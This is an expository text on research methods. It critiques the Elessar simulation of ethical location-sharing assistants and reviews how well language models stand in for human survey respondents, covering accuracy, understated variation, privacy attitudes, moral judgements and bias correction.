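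The researchers turned these choices into a utility matrix for each student, with preset numbers for pleasure, privacy, recognition and security. One student wanted to share with no one when at a conference with co-workers. The student received 1 for privacy if the assistant shared with no one and 0.5 if it shared with the companions. When the student was alone in a bar with a fake ID, sharing with no one was worth 2 for privacy. The student's total utility from a decision was a weighted sum of the four numbers.

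The simulated society had 580 users, each with an assistant. The researchers mapped them evenly to the students, so each student's policies and attitude appeared ten times. The users belonged to a small-world network, in which most people's contacts also know one another and a few random links connect distant groups. Pairs of users were co-workers, friends, relatives or strangers. At each step, every user moved to another of the eight places, with equal probability for each, and the assistants chose sharing policies. The researchers ran the simulation for 2,000 steps, three times for each setting, and compared four strategies:

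- Elessar: weigh the values of everyone involved.
- Primary: consider only the assistant's own user, as social networks generally do now.
- Conservative: choose the most restrictive policy, given everyone's preferences.
- Majority: choose the most common policy among those people prefer.

### A decision at Times Square

Elessar uses VIKOR, a method for choosing between options when criteria conflict. VIKOR looks for a compromise close to an ideal solution (Opricovic and Tzeng, 2004, *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*). Ajmeri and colleagues apply it to their example of Frank, the student who has promised to tell his mother where he is, and Harold, the uncle who wants privacy. When the two meet at Times Square, Frank's assistant can share his location with everyone, with common friends or only with Frank's mother.

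For each value, the method calculates how far an option falls short of the best available result:

loss = weight × (best utility − this option's utility) / (best utility − worst utility).

S is the sum of an option's losses, and R is its largest single loss. A low S is good for the group as a whole, and a low R means that no one loses very much on any one value. The method combines them into a score, Q, where lower is better:

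Q = k × (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − k) × (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R).

The number k sets how much the group's total matters compared with the largest loss, and the example uses 0.5. The table leaves out values on which the three options are equal, because they add no loss.

| Share with | Frank's pleasure (weight 2) | Frank's recognition (weight 2) | Frank's security (weight 1) | Harold's privacy (weight 4) | S | R | Q |
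|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Frank's mother | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

If the assistant shares with everyone, Frank loses 0.5 in security and Harold loses 4 in privacy, so the total loss, S, is 4.5 and the largest single loss, R, is 4. If it shares only with Frank's mother, Frank loses 2 in pleasure, 2 in recognition and 1 in security, so S is higher, at 5, but R is only 2. The second option's Q is 0.5 × (5 − 4.5)/(6 − 4.5) + 0.5 × 0, or 0.17, so the assistant tells only Frank's mother.

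This result depends heavily on the numbers the researchers chose. If k were above 0.75, sharing with everyone would win. If Harold's privacy had a weight of 3 instead of 4, sharing with everyone would tie with sharing with Frank's mother. If the weight were below 2, sharing with everyone would win. But the 1.5 that Harold receives for privacy could be 0.1 or 100 without changing the result, because the method divides each loss by the range of utilities.

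An option can affect the result even if it loses. Without the option of sharing with common friends, the other two would tie at 0.50, because one has the lower S and the other the lower R. Choosing which policies to list in a survey that seeds such a simulation is therefore part of the ethical decision.

Elessar also has a threshold, h. The assistant takes the option with the lowest Q if that option leads by at least h or is also best on both S and R. Otherwise, it may take any option whose Q is within h of the lowest. Sharing only with Frank's mother leads by 0.33 but isn't best on S. Ajmeri and colleagues don't state h for the example, but VIKOR's usual threshold for three options is 0.5. At that threshold, the assistant could share with everyone.

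*Extended VIKOR method in comparison with outranking methods*, a later paper, adds a weight stability analysis to VIKOR that can be used to report this kind of dependence. The analysis calculates the interval within which a weight can vary without changing the result. For Harold's privacy, the interval would start at 3, only 1 below the chosen weight of 4.

### What the simulation found

The simulation measured how people fared in four ways. Average experience is the mean utility across the society, and best and worst experience are the highest and lowest utility that anyone gets in an interaction. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period. These are the results for the society with mixed privacy attitudes:

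| Strategy | Average experience | Best experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Conservative | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar did best on every measure except best experience, where the majority strategy was slightly ahead. The clearest difference was in worst experience, where Elessar's result was about half as bad as the next-best strategy's. The conservative strategy did worst, so designers can't assume that sharing less is always safer. For example, a user caught in a hurricane may want everyone to know where she is.

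Ajmeri and colleagues also simulated societies dominated by cautious, conscientious or casual users. In all three, Elessar had the highest fairness, and its worst experience was less bad than that of any other method. However, the majority method had a slightly higher average in the casual society (1.387 against 1.383).

The fairness result adds little to the results for best and worst experience. In the mixed society, 1 divided by the gap between Elessar's best and worst experience is 0.275, almost the same as its reported fairness, and the figures for the other strategies are similarly close. The best experience hardly varies between strategies, so fairness mostly repeats the comparison of worst experience. This measure would also improve if the best-off users became worse off and nobody benefited.

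### Ten copies of 58 people

A society of 580 simulated users contains no more information about people than the 58 students provided. If half of the students would share with friends, the margin of error for that proportion is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for 580 separate respondents. The 13-point margin also assumes a random sample from the population of interest, but only about 11 of these students were women.

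The statistical tests don't address this uncertainty either. The p-values, all below 0.01, show that the differences between strategies in the simulation are unlikely to come from chance events in the program, such as who happened to be at the airport. Running the simulation 100 times as long would make differences one-tenth as large statistically significant without adding any respondents. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) warns more generally that simulation results are not direct evidence about the people or groups that the agents represent.

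The reported effect sizes need the same caution. Ajmeri and colleagues describe Elessar's advantages as large because they exceed 0.8 standard deviations. Its lead over majority in average experience is 0.029, which implies a standard deviation below 0.04. Individual experiences in a single interaction range from about −0.6 to 3.1, so this standard deviation must describe small fluctuations in the society's average rather than differences between people. Elessar's lead is large compared with those fluctuations but may be too small for a user to notice.

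### Who chose the numbers

The researchers assigned a utility to each policy by assuming that a student gets the most from the policy they chose and less as the assistant's choice moves away from it. The survey listed the policies in the order everyone, friends, companions and no one. If distance is the number of steps along that list, a student who prefers sharing with friends would mind sharing with everyone less than sharing with no one. Many students would probably feel the opposite, and the survey could have checked this by asking them to rank all four policies.

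Elessar uses the utilities to look for decisions with a high total and no large loss, and the simulation then evaluates the assistants by calculating average and worst experience from the same utilities. The primary strategy ignores companions, so some of them predictably fare badly under it. This setup doesn't completely guarantee Elessar's success, because VIKOR rescales the utilities before comparing them, and the majority strategy did beat Elessar on average experience in one society. But the comparison mostly shows that the method does what its designers built it to do, given the numbers they supplied.

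A tougher comparison would include a strategy that always chooses the policy with the highest total utility, and another that always protects the person who would fare worst. The majority strategy can't be maximising utility here, although Ajmeri and colleagues say it corresponds to doing so. It came second in the mixed society, and because decisions in this simulation don't affect where people go next, a strategy that maximised total utility in every interaction would also have the highest average.

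The simulation also assumes that users moving between places are as likely to end up in a hurricane or a drug rehabilitation centre as in a library. This gives rare but serious situations the same weight as ordinary ones. That may be reasonable for a stress test, but the resulting average doesn't describe a typical week.

Most importantly, no respondent judged what the assistants did. The students said which policies they preferred, and the simulation calculated how satisfied they would be. A student might object to an assistant that overrides her choice for a companion's sake, even if the calculated utility is high. Another might accept a policy she didn't choose once she learned why the assistant had picked it.

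Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge three threats to validity, and each of their remedies is partial:

| Threat | Their remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation is a limited way to evaluate assistants | Base the simulated societies on data from users | The data don't cover people's reactions to the assistants |
| People may experience sharing differently in reality than in a survey | Use immersive scenarios | The events are still imagined |
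| The sample may not represent the population, and no survey can cover every context | Simulate societies with different privacy attitudes | All the societies come from the same 58 students |

They also say that the results were stable in societies of different sizes and connectedness. This is a useful test of the assumptions about the network, but not of those about the students or the utilities.

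Inconsistencies in the paper also make the simulation hard to repeat. With ten links each, 580 users would have 2,900 links in total, but the paper reports 3,445. Its discussion says that majority had the best average in the cautious society, but the results show this for the casual society. These are probably slips, and they don't affect the main comparison, but published code would let others check.

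### Testing whether the ranking holds

A researcher can resample the students to find out how much the results depend on which ones were surveyed. The program draws 58 students at random from the original 58, allowing repeats, so about 21 are left out each time. It then builds a new society, runs all four strategies and records their ranking. Suppose that in 500 repetitions Elessar ranks first on worst experience 490 times but first on average experience only 340 times (invented results). Only the claim about the worst-off would then be fairly secure. Resampling can't correct for groups that the survey missed, so the researcher would still need to recruit people other than students.

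More runs also help, though they address a different uncertainty. Freedman and colleagues ran each comparison 20 times. In *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations*, Kammler (2025) also averages results over 20 runs of a simulation in which restaurant guests and owners respond to a new rule. In the University of Waterloo's *SOME-REP*, a teaching exercise based on the model of urban sprawl, students calculate the mean and standard deviation of 20 runs and discuss how many runs are needed. If three runs give nearly the same answer, the computing time is better spent on resampled respondents.

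Researchers should also vary the conversion from answers to utilities. For the location study, they could compare two conversions, one with equal steps between ratings and one in which bad outcomes count double. Combining each with three values of k, and with both equal and realistic frequencies of places, gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings. Utilities have no natural unit, so a change in average experience from 1.3 to 2.1 may mean nothing. Changes in rank are easier to interpret. Researchers might report, for example, that Elessar came first on worst experience in all 12 settings and on average experience in seven. They should also name the settings in which another strategy came first, because a designer may consider one of those the most realistic.

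The rules for how agents interact need testing too. Diallo, Shults and Wildman (2020), in *Minding morality*, simulated a city with a majority and a minority group. They kept the starting conditions the same and changed only how likely people were to interact, given their group, age and gender. They report that these interaction norms significantly change the policy implications of a simulation. They also propose checking a simulated society against the real one before and after introducing a policy. If users agreed, the location study could use their sharing records to check whether its simulation reproduces how often people share in each place before using it to compare assistants.

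A simulation could also vary the information the assistant has. Elessar needs the companion's preferences, so the companion's own assistant would have to reveal them. *PACCART* (2023), which concerns software agents that settle privacy conflicts between users, points out that an agent's offers can easily give away its user's privacy constraints. In one version of the simulation, the assistant could be told only that the companion is a co-worker and have to guess the rest. If Elessar's advantage disappears in that version, that advantage depends on information that a privacy-conscious companion may refuse to provide.

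None of these tests shows whether people would approve of the decisions, so researchers have to show the decisions to new respondents to find out. Comparing the decisions with existing answers is cheaper. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), for example, compares the choices of language-model agents with the human choices in the Moral Machine data. But existing answers may not cover the situations in which two strategies differ.

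For the location study, the researcher could collect cases from the simulation in which Elessar and majority chose different policies, since cases in which they agree can't show which is better. Each new respondent would read the situation and both decisions in random order, then rate how acceptable each decision is. Half the respondents would take the user's place and half the companion's. The descriptions should not mention methods or values, because someone who knows that one assistant uses an "ethical" method may rate it higher for that reason alone.

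Elessar's main advantage was in the worst experience, so the analysis should compare the share of respondents who rate each strategy's decisions 1 or 2 out of 7. Average ratings could hide that advantage, and the single lowest rating could easily come from a careless click. If 12 percent of companions strongly object to Elessar's decisions and 25 percent to the majority strategy's (invented figures), the simulated advantage for the worst-off has some support from people. If the shares are equal, the utilities probably failed to capture what people mind. The researcher should also report how often the two strategies disagreed, because a clear advantage in 3 percent of interactions matters less than the same advantage in 30 percent.

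## Using language models as respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a particular person or type of person would. Simulated respondents are openly artificial, unlike recruited people who secretly paste in chatbot answers. They can also answer questions that nobody asked the people they imitate, which the rule-based users in *Elessar*'s simulated society cannot do.

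Researchers use language models as respondents for three purposes, and each needs a different kind of accuracy. In a pilot, simulated respondents only have to reveal which questions are likely to fail. To fill gaps in human data, they have to predict what particular people would have said. To replace people, they have to reproduce the whole spread of opinion, including who disagrees with whom.

### Labels, earlier answers and interviews

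The simplest method is to describe a person to the model by demographic traits. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a person's age, gender, race, marital status, education, income and politics, and told it to answer from that person's perspective.

A second method uses the person's answers to other questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how Argyle and colleagues did this with 12 questions from a 2016 American election survey. For each respondent, they had GPT-3 predict each answer from the other 11.

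The third method starts with a long interview. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and their views on social issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate a person's answer to each question, the researchers' program included the whole transcript in the prompt and told the model to imitate the interviewee.

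With all three methods, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely answers.

### What "85 percent as accurate" means

Park and colleagues tested their agents on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The agents gave the same answer as their interviewees 68.85 percent of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the interviewees repeated their own answers 81.25 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a "normalised accuracy" of 0.85.

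Suppose Ana answers ten questions about location sharing and gives the same answer to eight of them two weeks later. Her agent matches seven of her first answers. Its normalised accuracy is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, although it got three of the ten wrong.

The division accounts for people not always answering the same question the same way. But the result looks impressive partly because many survey questions have one very common answer. The paper's revised version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses a newer model (Claude Opus 5.5) and 150 questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies it reports.

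| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Progress from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic labels | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

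Someone who knew nothing about the individuals would therefore score 0.75. Demographic labels add almost nothing to that score, while interviews and survey answers do raise it. Interviews clearly beat survey answers in the first version, but the two performed equally well in the revision, so a researcher who already has a long questionnaire from each respondent may not need the interview.

Neither source helped predict how people behaved. In five economic games played for real money, none of the prompted simulations predicted people's choices more accurately than the average choice did.

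### Why simulated people agree too much

A model that predicts individuals' answers as accurately as possible can misrepresent how much a population disagrees. In an invented example, 60 percent of women in their thirties would accept the assistant's sharing and 40 percent wouldn't. Given only a woman's age and sex, a model is most accurate if it always predicts "accept", which is right 60 percent of the time. If it instead predicted "accept" for a random 60 percent of the women, it would reproduce the 60/40 split but be right only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Raising the temperature has the same drawback, because it makes the answers vary without matching them to the people who would give them.

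Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT simulate each of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 election surveys about 30 times, rating on a scale from 0 to 100 the person's feelings towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants. ChatGPT's ratings were close to the human ones on average but varied less. The researchers then estimated how characteristics such as age and party were related to the ratings. Of these estimates, 48 percent differed significantly from those based on the real answers, and 32 percent of those that differed had the opposite sign.

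Small changes to the prompt also changed the results, and the same prompt gave different answers in April and July 2023. Nobody can rerun the original analysis, because the company withdrew that version of the model in September.

Newer language models still give less varied answers than people do. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, answers simulated from demographic labels had a standard deviation 0.70 times that of human answers. Using interviews and survey answers together raised the ratio to 0.87. When both models worked from demographic labels, the older GPT-4o understated the variation less than Claude Opus 5.5 did.

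Simulated people also react too strongly to experiments. Across five experiments, the median overestimate of the effect was 8.2-fold with demographic labels and 4.9-fold with interviews and survey answers. A researcher who used a 4.9-fold overestimate to plan a sample size would recruit about 17 people per group when the study needed 400. In the one experiment where real people showed no significant effect, simulations based on labels and simulations based on survey answers produced significant effects in opposite directions.

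### Privacy

Privacy surveys are closer to the location study. *Generative AI for surveys on payment apps* (Takahashi and Park, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, compared ChatGPT-4o's answers with those of 2,465 people surveyed in the Netherlands. The model matched several patterns in the survey, including that people who worried about privacy saw more risk in the apps and that users saw more benefit than non-users.

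But the model's answers varied too little. Most of the simulated people were "privacy fundamentalists", the most concerned of three standard types, which did not match the Dutch survey. The share of fundamentalists stayed high when the prompt placed these people in the United States instead of the Netherlands. Adding demographic details produced little variation, and when many were added at once, some had too much influence on the answers and others too little, in unpredictable ways.

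A study of location sharing that used such respondents would probably make sharing look less acceptable than it is. Yet in the drone survey by Xu and Malkin, the answers that people had apparently taken from chatbots expressed less concern about privacy than the rest. The bias can evidently go either way, so researchers can't remove it with a standard correction.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 tests of 12 models, based on 15 earlier studies of people. One test is about whether a promise of regulation makes people more willing to use location-based services. The models averaged between 50 and 64 points out of 100, and newer or larger models didn't reliably do better.

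These scores flatter the models. Eleven of the tests concern behaviour, and most compare how often people do something under two conditions. If r is the rate under one condition divided by the rate under the other, the published formula for r above 1 is

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100),

with r capped at 100. A simulation that shows no effect at all (r = 1) gets 50 points. If 70 percent of simulated people disclose something under one condition and 50 percent under the other, the score is 54. To exceed 95, the behaviour has to be more than 63 times as common under one condition. Li and colleagues report scores above 95 on some behaviour tests when they prompted the model to reason under limited attention and weigh costs against benefits. By this formula, those scores may reflect wildly exaggerated effects, not a close match to people.

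### Simulated users who talk to an agent

Developers also use models to play the customer when they test an agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked this practice with τ-Bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks a shop's agent to change or return orders. They changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with one model and 75.9 percent with another, so a developer could mistake a change of simulated customer for an improvement in the agent.

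They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of the tasks with the same agent. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of success with simulated users, from 0 to 100 percent, so the simulated average was 50 percent. American participants succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. The two averages are close, but the gap at each level averaged 15.1 percentage points. Americans succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where simulated users always failed, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where simulated users succeeded 60 percent of the time. Some of the gap on the tasks where simulated users always failed may be luck, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and simulated users can fail five times at a task that isn't impossible.

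The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, who also succeeded less often (39.4 percent against 50.6 percent). A developer who relied on simulated users would have missed this disadvantage. For the location study, a simulated student arguing with her assistant is therefore a poor substitute for letting real students use the assistant.

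### Moral judgements

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an early study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with human ratings at 0.95. A correlation this high shows that the model and people put the scenarios in nearly the same order, but not that their ratings were equally severe or made for the same reasons.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with respondents in two earlier surveys of 125 and 742 people. The respondents had read about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing for services he never provided. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it internally, to an authority, or to the press. The models largely reproduced people's ranking of the doctor's moral character across these four responses, but their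 average ratings typically differed from the human averages by 1.1 to 1.4 points on a six-point scale. One model's character ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.92, but a high correlation is easy to get with only four averages, and the model rated silence and going to the press almost identically (4.09 and 4.08).

People and models differed more in how they rated the doctor's motives. In the smaller survey, people rated the desire to help no higher in a doctor who reported the fraud than in one who kept quiet, while all five models rated it higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the doctor who reported the colleague as more hostile towards him, by 0.66 points, but this difference was smaller or absent in the models' ratings.

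In a follow-up, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found the same charitable reading in four newer Claude models. They also gave another model, Gemma 4 12B, a similar story about an insurance employee and let it explain his behaviour in its own words. A wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues appeared in 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's answers, depending on the version, compared with 0 to 1 percent of the model's. When the researchers added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, 55 to 93 percent of the model's answers mentioned such a motive.

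This is a serious weakness in a pilot that relies on free-text answers to reveal unexpected reasons. Some people may suspect that the location assistant shares because its maker profits from sharing. If the scenario doesn't mention money, simulated respondents may never bring up this motive.

Models can also agree with people on one moral question but not on another. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models reliably simulated some stages of people's thinking about healthcare decisions but deviated systematically when the decision had consequences. A study that validates simulated respondents on permissibility would therefore need to validate them separately on blame.

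### A model judging an AI agent

In a study of software agents, a simulated respondent judges something like itself. Direct evidence on how this affects its answers is hard to find. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, which is a government policy rather than an agent's conduct. A study by Choi and colleagues gives some reason to suspect an effect, because models chose the compromises written by GPT-5 much more often than people did.

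If a language model rated all software agents too favourably by the same amount, the bias would cancel out when comparing two sharing policies for the assistant, but not when comparing the assistant with a human secretary.

Existing experiments could provide human answers to compare with those of simulated respondents. Carro and Lagnado, for example, had people separately rate a human user, a language model and the tool that carried out the model's instructions. Researchers could ask simulated respondents the same questions and check whether they shift blame from the language model to the user. Since the published results may be in the training data of the model simulating the respondents, researchers should also test new scenarios and record that model's answers before showing the scenarios to people.

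### Piloting an instrument

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested simulated respondents on a local survey in Baltimore. They simulated each of 1,271 people who had answered the survey in 2025, using the person's background and answers to 258 questions. In July 2026, they registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before 1,161 residents answered them, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

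The table shows how well the predicted order of the questions matched the real one. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match. The last column shows how well one random half of the residents predicted the other half, which indicates how much of the order is noise.

| What the questions were ranked by | Model and residents | Two halves of the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
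| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation was useful for predicting which questions would get high or low answers, and so for finding those that nearly everyone would answer at the same end of the scale. It was much worse at predicting which questions would divide people. In the location study, it might show that nobody accepts sharing a clinic visit with everyone, but it wouldn't reliably show whether opinion on sharing with friends is lukewarm or split. Even the averages were sometimes far off. The model predicted that 64 percent of residents had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5 percent had.

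Simulated respondents can also test whether a study runs properly, which doesn't require realistic answers. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that turns a published study into a program. A language model extracts the materials, procedure and analysis from the paper, links each detail to its source, and flags whatever is missing or contradictory. The researcher corrects and approves this description, and then the tool writes the program. The Show command presents information to participants, and the Ask command collects their answers. Ordinary code handles the rest, such as assigning people to conditions.

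A trial run of the location study could reveal that one set of scenarios never appears, or that the analysis fails to reverse-score a question. The tool can also keep an answer out of a simulated participant's memory, which is convenient for isolated questions. But a researcher piloting the order of the scenarios needs to leave memory on, because real respondents remember what they have just read.

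Twelve social scientists each tried the tool on a study they knew. All of them finished, after reviewing 98 flagged problems in total. This shows that researchers can use the tool, but it doesn't show that the simulated participants answer like people. Liu and colleagues say that such runs can't replace human evidence.

### Filling gaps and correcting the bias

Each respondent in the location study reads eight of the 24 scenarios. A model could use those eight answers and the person's background to predict the other 16. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing simulated respondents this way, by having the model predict a person's answers to one set of questions from their answers to a different set.

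If other respondents have answered the missing questions, an ordinary statistical model may do as well as a language model. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, decision trees trained on other people's answers were right 72.6 percent of the time, against 72.8 percent for the best prompted simulation. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 language models on its own quality score. The best reached 0.81, a statistical model fitted to other respondents reached 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89. Language models are more useful for a new question that nobody has answered, but then there are no human answers to check the predictions against.

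Prediction-powered inference deals with this by asking a small random sample of people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains the principle: the human answers correct the model's bias, and the large number of model answers reduces the variance. For an average, the estimate is

average model answer for everyone + average of (human answer − model answer) for the people asked.

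Suppose a panel company has background profiles of 10,000 people, and a model predicts that 70 percent of them would accept the assistant sharing with friends. The researcher asks 200 of them, chosen at random, whether they would accept it (all figures are invented).

| | Person accepts | Person doesn't accept |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts "accept" | 112 | 32 |
| Model predicts "doesn't accept" | 8 | 48 |

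Among these 200, the model predicted that 72 percent (144 people) would accept, but only 60 percent (120 people) did. The prediction was 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 70 − 12 = 58 percent.

The 10,000 predictions improve precision modestly. They reduce the margin of error from 6.8 points with the 200 human answers alone to about 6.0, roughly the same improvement as adding 50 respondents. This assumes that the model predicts 80 percent of people's answers correctly. If it predicted only 70 percent correctly, with the same overall bias, the margin would be about 7.5 points, which is worse than using the human answers alone. An extension called PPI++ reduces this risk by giving poor predictions less weight.

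The correction also applies only to the figure it was calculated for. If 5 percent of the panel have been stalked, an overall error of 12 points could be the average of a 30-point error among them and an 11-point error among everyone else. The sample of 200 would include only about ten people who have been stalked, far too few to calculate a separate correction for them.

### When each use is defensible

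Piloting a survey with language models needs the least justification, provided that people still answer the final survey. Researchers can use simulated respondents to find programming errors and extreme questions, then run think-aloud interviews and a small human pilot as usual. They shouldn't drop a question because the simulated answers all agree, or use the simulated effect to decide how many people to recruit. *Plausible but Not Valid* likewise accepts using language models to predict the direction of an effect in a pilot, but recommends a statistical model for power calculations.

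Using a language model to fill in missing survey answers is defensible only if it predicts held-back answers better than both a simple statistical model and always guessing the most common answer, and if the researcher corrects the result using a random human sample. The report should give the number of people who answered, never counting simulated respondents, and the exact model version, prompt, temperature and date. If a second model or a reworded prompt leads to a different conclusion, the original conclusion isn't ready to publish. A researcher who wants to use the filled-in answers for a simulated society should compare how much they vary with how much the human answers vary.

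Researchers can't defend replacing people with language models when making claims about what people think. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that even a close match between simulated and human answers in past studies can't rule out a systematic bias in the next one, and that simple substitution is therefore unsuitable for research meant to confirm a hypothesis. Pew Research Center (2026) doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. Its own experiments and other studies found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement.

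A study without human respondents can still be sound if its subject is the models themselves, for example how a language model judges another agent's disclosure. Simulating people who are hard to recruit, such as those who have been stalked, could suggest questions to raise in interviews, but researchers will rarely have enough human answers to check whether the simulated ones are right.
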